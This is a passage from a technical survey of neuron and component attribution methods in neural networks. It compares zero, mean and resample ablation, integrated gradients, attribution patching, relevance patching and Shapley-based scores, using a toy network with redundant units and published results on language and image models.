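- Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered it.
- Ablating at every position in the sentence also lowered it.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging, instead of averaging first, raised it.

Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. Even with the method fixed, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The 87% was an average over prompts, and the circuit's behavior varied widely from one prompt to another.

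Later work suggests that the choice between zero and mean ablation matters a lot in some models and hardly at all in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the same units both ways and measured accuracy on grammar tests. The drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five model families, including Llama and Mistral, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Mean activations in the five families are almost zero, so the two methods insert nearly the same value, but in GPT-2 the means are often far from zero. Much of the early evidence that scores are sensitive to this choice came from GPT-2, so it may overstate the problem for other models.

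Results on Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the outputs of the five heads most important for a set of maths problems with zeros lowered accuracy by 40.6 points, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3 points. This difference was smaller than the variation between samples of the data.

Resampling can still do much more damage than replacing activations with means or zeros. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, ablated a random half of the attention neurons (the individual numbers that heads produce) in Mistral 7B. Replacing their activations with means reduced accuracy at predicting the next token from 60% to 50%, and using zeros reduced it to 48%. Using activations from random or generated text reduced it to between 18% and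 27%.

Researchers often use ablation to judge other attribution methods, so the reference value also affects which methods seem to work. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient-based methods that did well under patching did much worse under zero ablation. Optimal ablation has not settled which reference value to use. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) offers it as one way to search for circuits, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still used patching for every method it compared on that benchmark.

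Li and Subramani (2026) ran the broadest recent check in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, covering six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. They used two gradient-based methods to select the top 10% of units for each prompt, and defined a task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of its prompts. They then set the whole circuit to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing a random set of the same size and type, because removing any large set of units tends to do some harm.

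Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts but not specific to their tasks. With one of the two selection methods, a typical prompt's circuit shared 88.6% of its units with the task's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more, on average, than ablating the circuits of other tasks. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the overlap was 3.9%, but the difference in accuracy loss was 29.4 points. A large ablation effect therefore doesn't show that a set of units is specific to the behaviour being studied, because the network may need those units for almost everything.

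Li and Subramani repeated these tests with mean ablation, and their conclusions held. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with one selection method and 0.80 with the other. The 0.7-point difference grew to 1.6 points, and the 29.4-point difference grew to 36.1.

The selection method made a bigger difference. For the same task, the two methods chose circuits of heads and MLP blocks with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while circuits chosen by the same method for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. However, Li and Subramani kept the circuits fixed in the mean-ablation check, so it does not establish that ranking units by zero ablation and by mean ablation would produce the same list.

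### Choosing the value to fit the question

Critics can fairly say that ablation is less direct than it sounds. If A outranks C with one reference value and C outranks A with another, the ranking depends partly on which value the researcher chose, so a complete description of the experiment has to include that value.

Miller and colleagues accept this: "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." They therefore choose the reference value to match the question. In the IOI example, the network has to work out that the next word should be a name, and then which name. Zero ablation suits a researcher looking for the units involved in both steps. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps the information that a name comes next, so it suits a researcher who only wants to know how the network chooses between the names. The two methods can rank a unit differently without either being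 wrong, because they answer different questions.

This is a good answer when the reference values delete different information, as zero and the mean do here. It still requires researchers to state the question, and a ranking published without its reference value is hard to interpret. Patching works best when two prompts match word for word except for the detail of interest, but such pairs aren't always available. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it, so patching position by position would replace "city" with "a" and "in" with "city".

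The answer is weaker for the choice between mean and resample ablation. Both remove what varies across a dataset and keep what is constant, so the same question could justify either, yet they can give different results, as they did when A and B were ablated together. Li and Janson make the question more precise by asking how well the network could perform without the unit's information, which only optimal ablation measures exactly.

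## The case for gradients: integrated gradients and relevance propagation inside the network

Exact ablation needs a separate run for every unit, whereas a single backward pass calculates the gradients for all units at once. A unit's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the unit's activation changes slightly. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda used gradients to estimate the effect of every possible patch between two inputs from two forward passes and one backward pass. For the MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium, these three passes replace 98,304 separate runs.

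In the four-unit network with all neurons at 1, ablation gives A and B scores of zero, while integrated gradients (IG) gives each of them 0.5, because its path starts where they still affect the output. Supporters of gradient methods can therefore argue that these methods are fairer to redundant units as well as faster. Whether they are fairer depends on which activations change along the path, and researchers have used several different paths for hidden units.

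### Why the scores add up

With a reference value rᵢ in place of zero, the IG formula becomes

IGᵢ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ (r + α(a − r)) dα.

Here a is the list of actual activations and r the list of reference values. The formula comes from a more general result. Suppose a layer's activations follow any smooth path from r to a as α goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

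dF/dα = Σᵢ ∂F/∂aᵢ × daᵢ/dα.

Each term is the part of the change that comes through one unit. If a unit's score is its term integrated over the path, the scores sum to F(a) − F(r), the total change in output, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This property is called completeness. IG is the special case of a straight path, on which daᵢ/dα is always aᵢ − rᵢ.

Integrated gradients also assigns zero, along every path, to a unit that has no effect on the output, such as D, however strongly that unit correlates with one that does. This is an advantage over conditional Shapley values, which gave D as much credit as C.

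The axioms do not settle which path to use. *Interpretability*, an online essay that defends IG, concedes that the axioms people mostly agree on identify a class of path methods rather than a single method.

### Paths for hidden units

*How Important Is a Neuron?*, by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, introduced conductance, which is computed by gradually changing the network's input and letting the hidden units' activations change as a result. For an image classifier, the path might start with a black image and brighten it into the photograph. A unit's conductance is the part of the output's change that flows through that unit.

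Their formula added up the effect of every pixel on the unit, and it was slow enough that they limited one comparison to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that the sum over pixels collapses to

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα,

where y is the unit's activation. Conductance is therefore a path integral over the hidden layer, on the path that the layer takes as the input changes. To estimate it, a researcher runs the network on a series of blended inputs, multiplies the gradient at each one by the change in the unit since the previous one, and adds up the products.

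Conductance did well in Dhamdhere and colleagues' tests on an image classifier with 5,484 filters. Ablating an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the network's prediction for an image. They also trained new classifiers on small sets of filters chosen by each scoring method. Classifiers using five filters chosen by conductance averaged 68.9% accuracy over four tasks, compared with 56.9% for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the averages were 87.8% and 84.4%.

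Later work on language models uses two variants:

- **IG-inputs**, from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, also moves the input, but averages the gradient over the path and then multiplies by the unit's total change.
- **IG-activations**, from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, leaves the input alone and moves the hidden activations themselves in a straight line from their values on one input to their values on another.

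The shortcut in IG-inputs can break completeness. Suppose a layer has a single unit with activation y = α², which rises slowly at first and then faster. If the output is y², it rises from 0 to 1 over the path, and conductance gives the unit a score of 1. IG-inputs averages the gradient, 2α², over the path and gives it 2/3. The two methods agree if the unit's activation changes at a steady rate.

### When only one unit moves

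The result for general paths has an awkward consequence for IG. Suppose unit i moves from its reference value to its actual activation while every other unit in the layer stays at its actual activation. Then daⱼ/dα is zero for all the other units, and the sum has only one term left. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, that term is

IGᵢ = F(a) − F(a; aᵢ ← rᵢ),

which is exactly the drop in output from ablating unit i. The integral adds nothing that a single ablation run would not have given, and redundant units get no credit, just as in ablation. They share credit only if they move together.

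Different paths therefore give different scores to the four-unit network, even with the same reference value of zero and all neurons ending at 1:

| Path | A | B | C | D | Top unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron rises alone, with the others at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | C |
| All four rise together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | C |
| A rises fully before B starts | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | A |

The last path could occur under conductance if A responds to a dim image and B only to a bright one. A then brings the capped term to its cap by itself, so B ties with the useless D even though A and B have the same activation on the final input.

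Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, use another path, which scales a neuron's weight from zero to its trained value. As written, their formula changes one neuron at a time, so the result above applies, and the integral equals the change in output from setting that weight to zero. A high score meant that a neuron had a large influence on the model's preferred answer, which was sometimes wrong. Pruning high-scoring neurons from one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat raised its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 44.9% to 49.7%.

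### The path researchers run in practice

The published formulas for IG-activations are ambiguous on this point. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, compares the versions of IG in an appendix. Its formula for IG-activations sets a single unit y to a series of intermediate values and changes nothing else. If the formula is taken literally, IG reduces to ablation on this path.

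Two descriptions of the computation imply a different path, in which a whole layer moves together while the other layers respond as usual. *MIB* gives the amount of computation as the number of steps times the number of layers, whereas moving units one at a time would make it grow with the number of units. Marks and colleagues likewise explain that they can process any number of units in parallel as long as none depends on another, which is true of neurons in the same layer. Arora and colleagues built on Marks and colleagues' code, so they probably used this path too.

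If so, redundant neurons share credit only when they are in the same layer. The six redundant neurons that Shilov and colleagues studied after the word "an" are all in different layers. With nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers already ablated, moving one layer at a time would change little except one of the six. Each neuron's score would then be close to its individual ablation effect, which is at most about 0.01, even though ablating all six together raises the divergence by 4.5.

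Changing one layer's activations at a time also makes it harder to rank units across the whole network. The scores within a layer add up to the effect of replacing that layer's activations. This total differs between layers, so a neuron in layer 5 and one in layer 20 receive shares of different totals. Conductance instead changes the input, which changes the activations in every layer, so redundant units in different layers can share credit.

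### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, the method Nanda proposed, replaces the path with a single gradient at the actual activations:

score = (aᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂F/∂aᵢ (a).

The reference value rᵢ is usually the unit's activation on another input. The formula uses the output's current slope with respect to the unit to estimate how much the output would change if the unit were set to rᵢ. This estimate equals the ablation effect if the output is linear in the unit between its current activation and rᵢ.

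Gradient times activation can underestimate or overestimate a unit's contribution. It gives a saturated unit zero, because the slope there is zero. It overestimates when the output is ReLU(y − 1) and y is 1.1. The output is then 0.1, but the slope is 1, so the estimate is 1.1.

Marks and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patching in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using sparse autoencoder features as units. Attribution patching was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream (the running sum to which each layer adds its output). IG with ten steps was much more accurate there.

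The errors can be far larger in deeper models. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested attribution patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the IOI task. In GPT-2 Large, the attribution patching scores for whole MLP outputs, not individual neurons, had a Pearson correlation of 0.006 with the exact patching results, so they were practically useless as estimates of them.

These comparisons treat exact patching as the right answer. This makes sense if gradients are meant to approximate patching with less compute, but it undercuts the claim that gradients are fairer to redundant units. A perfect approximation would give A and B zero, so a method that shares credit between them would score worse.

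Dhamdhere and colleagues' results may show this effect. They took the ten filters that each method scored highest and compared their scores with the effects of ablating the filters one by one. The correlation with the ablation effects was 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.79 for conductance. They argued that ablating single filters artificially favours gradient times activation, because such an ablation resembles calculating a gradient in one large step. Conductance did better at choosing filters for new classifiers. A score that correlates less with ablation is therefore not necessarily worse.

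### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes another approach to unreliable gradients. It starts with the output and works backwards, dividing each unit's credit among the units that feed into it in proportion to their contributions. The rules are designed to keep the total credit the same from layer to layer.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combined LRP with attribution patching in a method they call relevance patching, or RelP. It still multiplies the change in a unit's activation by a slope, but takes the slope from a simplified copy of the network in which the nonlinear steps are frozen at their values on the current input:

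- **Normalisation** divides a layer's activations by their overall size. RelP treats that size as a constant.
- **Attention** takes a weighted average of information from earlier words. RelP treats the weights as constants.
- **Activation functions** in these models multiply a value x by a factor that depends on x. RelP treats the factor as a constant.
- **Gates** multiply two values together. RelP halves the gradient that passes through them.

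The last rule prevents double counting. If the output is the product of two values that are both 1, each has a gradient of 1, so multiplying gradient by activation gives scores that add up to 2, although the output is 1. The rule halves each score to 1/2, which matches IG from a reference of zero. Arora and colleagues prove that, with this rule and a reference value of zero, RelP satisfies completeness in Llama-style networks without an integral. When the reference comes from another input, the frozen constants do not match that input, so the scores need not add up to the difference between the two outputs.

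On the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP raised the correlation with exact patching from 0.006 to 0.956, with the same number of passes. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Freezing the attention weights means that a unit whose only role is to change where a later head attends gets no credit for it.

Whether RelP gives redundant units credit depends on how the network implements the redundancy. Suppose A and B are both 1 and the network divides their sum by its absolute value, (A + B)/|A + B|. The result is 1 whether one neuron is active or both, so the ordinary gradient is zero. RelP freezes the denominator at 2 and gives each neuron 1/2. But if the network calculates the capped term as 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B), the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0. Its frozen factor is therefore 0, and neither neuron gets any credit, even though the redundancy on this input is the same. IG from zero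 still gives each neuron 1/2 in the ReLU network if A and B rise together.

### Subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons

The best evidence for gradients comes from Arora and colleagues' study of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", each paired with a phrase whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. The output was the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. The study used four types of sentence, with 300 pairs of each type for scoring neurons and 40 for testing.

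They ranked units by IG or RelP and kept the highest-scoring ones as a circuit. To test faithfulness, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its mean and measured how much of the behaviour remained. To test completeness (unrelated to the IG property of the same name), they replaced the circuit instead and took the same measurement.

With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons gave near-perfect results on both tests. IG needed more neurons to match this, even though it used ten backward passes and RelP used one. RelP also did better when Arora and colleagues replaced the paired sentences with a reference value of zero.

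The second test matters most for redundancy. If many neurons outside the circuit could also have produced the behaviour, it would have persisted without the 200. It mostly disappeared, so RelP seems to have found nearly all the neurons that could sustain it, at least under mean ablation and on sentences built from the same templates. However, both tests evaluate the set as a whole, so they don't show that the neuron ranked tenth matters more than the one ranked fiftieth.

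The choice of unit also affected the results. Arora and colleagues scored neurons inside the MLP, before the layer mixes them into its output. Circuits made from coordinates of the MLP's output had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made from these neurons. Marks and colleagues had scored output coordinates in Pythia-70M and needed about 1,500 of them to recover half of the model's performance on the same task. That result had made neurons look like poor units for circuits.

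A second experiment tested individual groups of high-scoring neurons. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used RelP to select 257 neurons and manually sorted 23 of these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Changing the "state" group did not, although its neurons also had high scores. Other units may have compensated, or the group's effect may have been too small.

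RelP's lead is less clear on *MIB*, where the circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues report the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and a perfect score, over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. For Llama 3.1, the averages over five tasks were:

| Method | Average gap |
|---|---|
| RelP | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching | 0.08 |
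| IG-inputs | 0.10 |
| IG-activations | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.74 |

Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method on the benchmark, but it only tied with attribution patching on average, and they reported the best of several RelP variants. Using gradients along a path instead of a single gradient also made the average worse. An advantage in scoring individual neurons therefore may not carry over to larger components.

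### Steps, unusual states and reference values

Researchers estimate IG from the gradient at a limited number of points, and the number and placement of these points can affect the ranking. In the four-unit network with B at 0.5, the exact scores are 0.667 for A and 0.7 for C. Marks and colleagues' formula uses ten points, starting at the reference value and stopping one step short of the actual activation. Seven fall before the capped term saturates, so A scores 0.7 and ties with C. Arora and colleagues' formula starts one step later and ends at the actual activation, so only six points fall before saturation and A scores 0.6.

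Completeness gives a check for this kind of error. The scores should add up to 1.7, but they add up to 1.75 with the first set of points and 1.6 with the second. If the error is larger than the gap between two units' scores, their order is unreliable.

More integration steps do not always make the scores more accurate. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje ablated the 10% of neurons furthest from their reference values in a small digit classifier and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the average error was 457.9 with ten steps, 458.5 with a hundred, and 457.3 with a single gradient. Completeness guarantees the correct total only for the whole layer, so even an exact integral can give the wrong total for a subset of its neurons. In the four-unit network with all neurons at 1, for example, A scores 0.5 although removing it does not change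 the output.

Another weakness is that the path passes through off-distribution states. A and B are always 0 or 1 in the data, but the straight path takes them through every value in between, and all their credit comes from the part where both are below 0.5. Ablating A alone creates a mismatch between two correlated neurons. Moving A and B together avoids that mismatch but relies on intermediate activations that never occur in the data. If the path instead runs through the input, the network can produce every combination of activations along it, though the blended inputs may look nothing like real ones.

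Some of this sensitivity shows up in benchmarks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on *MIB*, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions were particularly effective.

Reference values can cause disagreement even without correlated units. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained small networks on simulated tabular data with known feature effects and measured how well each method's scores tracked those effects. When they rescaled the numerical features to average zero, most methods broadly agreed, apart from plain gradients and one version of LRP. Without this rescaling, methods with a built-in reference of zero did worse on nonlinear effects. IG recovered when they set its reference to each feature's mean.

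Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they use different reference values. This probably matters for hidden units too, since researchers do not normally centre them, and in GPT-2 their means are often far from zero.

However, the study's simulated features were uncorrelated and did not interact, so it could not detect disagreement caused by redundancy. In the four-unit network, A and C swap ranks when A rises before B instead of alongside it, even though the reference value is zero in both cases.

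## The case for Shapley values: average over every combination of units

Ablation removes a unit while all the others stay in place, and integrated gradients (IG) follows one path through the network's possible states. Supporters of Shapley values object that a unit's contribution depends on which other units are present, so no single setting is the right one for measuring it. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) gives the example of two neurons where the network performs better with both or neither than with only one. Shapley values avoid the choice of a single setting by averaging a unit's contribution over every combination of the other units.

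### The formula and its axioms

Let V(S) be the network's performance, such as its accuracy, when the units in the set S work normally and all the others sit at their reference values. With n units, the Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what unit i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the units in S come before i, so the formula gives the same result as averaging over orders.

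Every size of S has the same total weight. With eight units, the empty set has a weight of 1/8, and the 35 sets of three other units share a weight of 1/8, or 1/280 each.

Shapley values are the only scores with all four of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the difference in V between the full network and the network with every unit absent.
- **Symmetry:** two units that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
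- **Null player:** a unit that never changes V scores zero.
- **Additivity:** if V is the sum of two measures, such as accuracy on two test images, a unit's score is the sum of its scores on each.

Ghorbani and Zou's proof shows how these properties determine the scores. It starts with a simple measure that equals 1 if every unit in some set R is present, and 0 otherwise. Units outside R must score zero, and units inside R must share the total of 1 equally. Any V is a weighted sum of such measures, so by additivity its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. For example, when A and B are each 0 or 1, min(1, A + B) equals A + B − AB. The first two terms give A and B a score of 1 each, and the last subtracts 1/2 from each, leaving both with 1/2.

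### Sharing credit among m redundant units

Suppose m units are interchangeable and any one of them is enough to produce an effect worth 1. If the units are added in random order, the first adds 1 and the others add nothing. Each unit is equally likely to be first, so each has a Shapley value of 1/m.

Units in a vital group can therefore rank below a lone unit that matters less than the group. If ten interchangeable units score 0.1 each, they all rank below a lone unit that scores 0.2, even though losing the group would do five times as much damage. Shilov and colleagues studied six neurons after the word "an", and removing all six raised the divergence by 4.5. If the six were fully interchangeable, each would score 0.75 and rank below a lone neuron whose removal raised the divergence by 1.

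Each unit also scores 1/m if the effect requires all m units, because the last one to join adds 1 and the others add nothing. Single ablation distinguishes this case from the one where any single unit is enough, since each unit scores 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

The shares also depend on what counts as a unit. If a researcher treats the ten interchangeable units as one, that unit scores 1 and ranks first. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing scores from different groupings, because each grouping defines a different problem.

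### Why SHAP is not one score

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the network with every possible set of units, and each extra unit doubles the number of sets. Researchers therefore estimate the values, and SHAP covers many ways of doing so. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes 24 algorithms, which differ in how they fill in absent features and estimate the average.

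KernelSHAP, one of the best-known methods for estimating Shapley values, runs the model with many different sets of features present and fits a linear function to the outputs. It weights the sets so that the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out that the match is exact only if the fit includes every set, and approximate if it uses a sample.

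Two recent papers on attention heads show how different the resulting scores can be. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) approximates Shapley values for the 704 heads of the language model TinyLlama using pairs of heads. This approximation could miss larger redundant groups. If three heads are interchangeable, for example, removing any one or two changes nothing.

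*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) also reports SHAP values for heads, but calculates them on a separate classifier that uses measurements from the heads to predict whether the model's answers are correct. A head can therefore score high because it is useful to the classifier, even if the language model doesn't rely on it.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou scored the convolutional filters of two image classifiers, Inception-v3 (17,216 filters) and SqueezeNet (2,976 filters). In their main experiment, V was Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet photographs. They fixed each absent filter's output at its mean and did not retrain the network. They included filters from every layer in the same random orderings, so redundant filters in different layers could share credit, which layer-by-layer IG does not allow.

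The sampling worked as follows:

1. Remove filters one by one in a random order and record how much accuracy falls each time.
2. Stop when accuracy drops below a threshold, and count the remaining filters as contributing nothing in that order.
3. Repeat with new orders, keeping an average and a confidence interval for each filter.
4. Continue sampling only those filters whose interval still includes the 100th-highest score.

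On SqueezeNet, the last step cut the number of samples by a factor of about 11, and the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from the full sampling. The calculation for Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

Removing the ten highest-scoring filters lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Removing the top 30 left accuracy no better than chance, and reaching that level with filters chosen by conductance took twice as many. Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters for individual classes of image. Removing the top filters by Shapley value lowered accuracy on those classes more than removing the top filters by single ablation.

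These results are good evidence that the top filters matter as a set, but weaker evidence about low-scoring filters, since belonging to a large redundant group can bring a filter's score close to zero.

Ghorbani and Zou also used negative scores to choose which filters to remove. They used SqueezeNet to classify faces by gender and set V to its accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and race. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%.

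In a network this fragile, redundant units can each get far less than half the credit of a lone unit. Removing a random 10% of filters was enough to break Inception-v3, so a filter earns almost all its credit in orders where it is among the first tenth removed. Suppose that removing both of two redundant filters lowers accuracy as much as removing one lone filter. The lone filter earns that credit in 10% of orders. Each redundant filter earns it only if both are in the first tenth and it is removed second, which happens in 0.5% of orders. Ignoring the credit that all filters share for the general breakdown, each redundant filter therefore scores a twentieth as much as the lone one, rather than half as much. Shapley values in such a network are much closer to ablation scores than they are in the four-unit network.

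### Weight size and importance

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, used Shapley values to test the common assumption that neurons with large weights are the important ones. Their method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, samples random orders of the neurons and sets absent neurons to zero. They trained digit classifiers with 5 to 200 hidden neurons, some with a penalty on large weights (regularisation) and some without.

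Without regularisation, a neuron's average weight size was almost uncorrelated with its Shapley value in networks of up to about 50 neurons, roughly the number the task needed. The correlation rose in wider networks. With regularisation, it was high at every width, especially under the L1 penalty, which pushes many weights close to zero.

Dixit and colleagues suggest that every neuron contributes in a network that is only just large enough, so the size of a neuron's weights is a poor guide to its importance. In wider networks, redundancy lets a few neurons dominate and build up large weights, while regularisation shrinks the rest. This is one possible explanation, which they did not test separately.

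Regularisation also affected how much the top of the ranking mattered. In networks with 200 neurons, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to chance with regularisation but only to 50% without it. Removing the other 160 did not harm the regularised networks and slightly lowered the accuracy of the unregularised ones.

Dixit and colleagues also scored the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral 8x7B. An expert is a block of neurons, and the model sends each token to two of the eight experts in each layer. Even with only 1,000 sampled orders, the calculation took almost nine days on one graphics processor. Removing the highest-scoring expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven in that layer made little difference. They concede that detecting redundancy would also require measuring how units interact.

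### Choosing which filters to freeze

Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, used Shapley values to train one network on a series of tasks without losing what it had already learned. After each task, they estimated every filter's value with Ghorbani and Zou's sampling techniques, froze the highest-scoring filters and left the rest trainable for later tasks.

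The experiment divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into ten tasks, and the network was not given the task each image came from. The paper's method reached 41.30% accuracy, compared with 38.42% for the best rival that stored no old images. However, another table in the paper lists the method's accuracy in the same setting as 39.42%, which would reduce the lead from 2.9 points to 1.0. When the network was given the task, the lead was larger, at 57.82% to 51.36%.

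The clearest comparison is with WSN, which also freezes part of the network after each task. On CIFAR-100, the Shapley method reached 79.76% and WSN reached 64.00% when each task could use half the network. But WSN selects individual weights instead of whole filters, so the gap does not measure the benefit of Shapley ranking alone.

Redundancy is a problem for this use because the highest-scoring units don't always make the best set. If C's output weight in the four-unit network were 0.4 instead of 0.7, A and B would have the two highest Shapley values, 0.5 each. Keeping only A and B would give an output of 1.0, but keeping only A and C would give 1.4.

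### Component attribution by regression

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) starts from a prediction task instead of a set of axioms. Its scores are meant to predict the effect of ablating many components at once. The method, COAR, ablates a random 5% or 10% of a network's components and records the margin by which the right class beats the best wrong one. It repeats this 50,000 to 200,000 times, then fits a linear regression for each input and uses each component's coefficient as its score.

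A test of COAR on a ResNet-50 image classifier ablated new random subsets, each containing 5% of the 22,720 filters. The margins COAR predicted had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual ones. Adding up the effects of single ablations gave a correlation of 0.34, and conductance did worse. COAR had an advantage because it was fitted to subsets of the same kind. But the low correlation for single ablations shows that their effects do not simply add up.

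The scores also helped to edit networks. Ablating eight filters lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy. Shah and colleagues also trained a smaller network on data in which a blue square often marked images of aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images lowered accuracy to 37%, and ablating 25 filters restored it to 84%.

COAR and Shapley values both average what a unit adds to different sets of other units, but they weight the sets differently. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a linear regression that weights every possible set equally produces Banzhaf values. Most sets contain about half the units, so Banzhaf values mainly measure what a unit adds when about half the others are present. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes weighted Banzhaf values,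 in which each other unit is present with probability p. COAR is close to the weighted Banzhaf value with p set to 0.90 or 0.95. A unit's Shapley value is the average of its weighted Banzhaf values over all p from 0 to 1.

For m interchangeable units with a joint effect of 1, a unit adds something only when the other m − 1 are all absent. The probability of this is (1 − p)^(m−1), which gives the following scores:

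| Method | Chance that each other unit is present | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| COAR, 5% ablated | 95% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | below 0.001 |
| Banzhaf | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Shapley | averaged from 0 to 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Single restoration | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A lone unit worth 0.2 therefore ranks below each member of a redundant pair under Shapley values, but above both under COAR. COAR's ranking is more useful for predicting the effect of removing a small share of the units, which rarely removes both members of a pair.

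### Does fair division measure causal importance?

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) defends using them to score neurons on the grounds that the division is fair, but it isn't obvious why a fair division should measure what a neuron does.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, focus on additivity, which game theorists have called "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms. They argue that additivity suits models whose features have separate effects much better than models whose features interact. If the output is a product of independent features that each average zero, all the features get the same score, whatever their values.

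They also describe beetles that grow longer wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. People tend to explain a beetle's long wings by citing the temperature, because neither mutation is necessary. When both mutations are present, Shapley values give the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. They rank the temperature first, as people do, so the example is mainly an objection to dividing the effect into shares at all.

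Defenders can reply that the scores have a causal meaning even without the fairness argument, because each term in the average is the result of an intervention. *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2020) interprets a unit's score as the expected increase in error from removing it after a random subset of the others has already been removed. This is a sensible measure for pruning, which removes many units. It is less useful for finding the effect of one particular change, since that effect is only one term in the average.

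Ancona and colleagues support their choice with a network of four neurons that outputs the larger of two numbers. Two of the neurons are each active on half the inputs, one is always active, and one is useless. Of the five scores they compare, only Shapley values give the first two neurons equal positive scores, the always-active neuron the highest score, and the useless neuron zero. But they leave out single ablation, which also does this. Removing the neurons one at a time produces mean squared errors of about 2.1, 2.1, 29.2 and 0, while the Shapley values are 6.25, 6.25, 37.5 and 0. The example therefore supports both methods over gradients, but not Shapley values over ablation.

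### Ties, reference values and broken networks

Sampling error can change the order of units with similar scores. In the four-unit network with all neurons at 1, each sampled order gives a credit of 1 to whichever of A and B comes first. With five sampled orders, there is a 37.5% chance that A or B gets this credit at least four times and ranks above C. With 1,000 orders, C is almost certain to rank first, but there is still a 97% chance that A and B receive different estimates and that chance alone decides which ranks higher.

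Ghorbani and Zou spend most of the samples on filters close to the cut-off. This helps when the scores differ, but interchangeable units have exactly the same score, so no amount of sampling can find a correct order for them.

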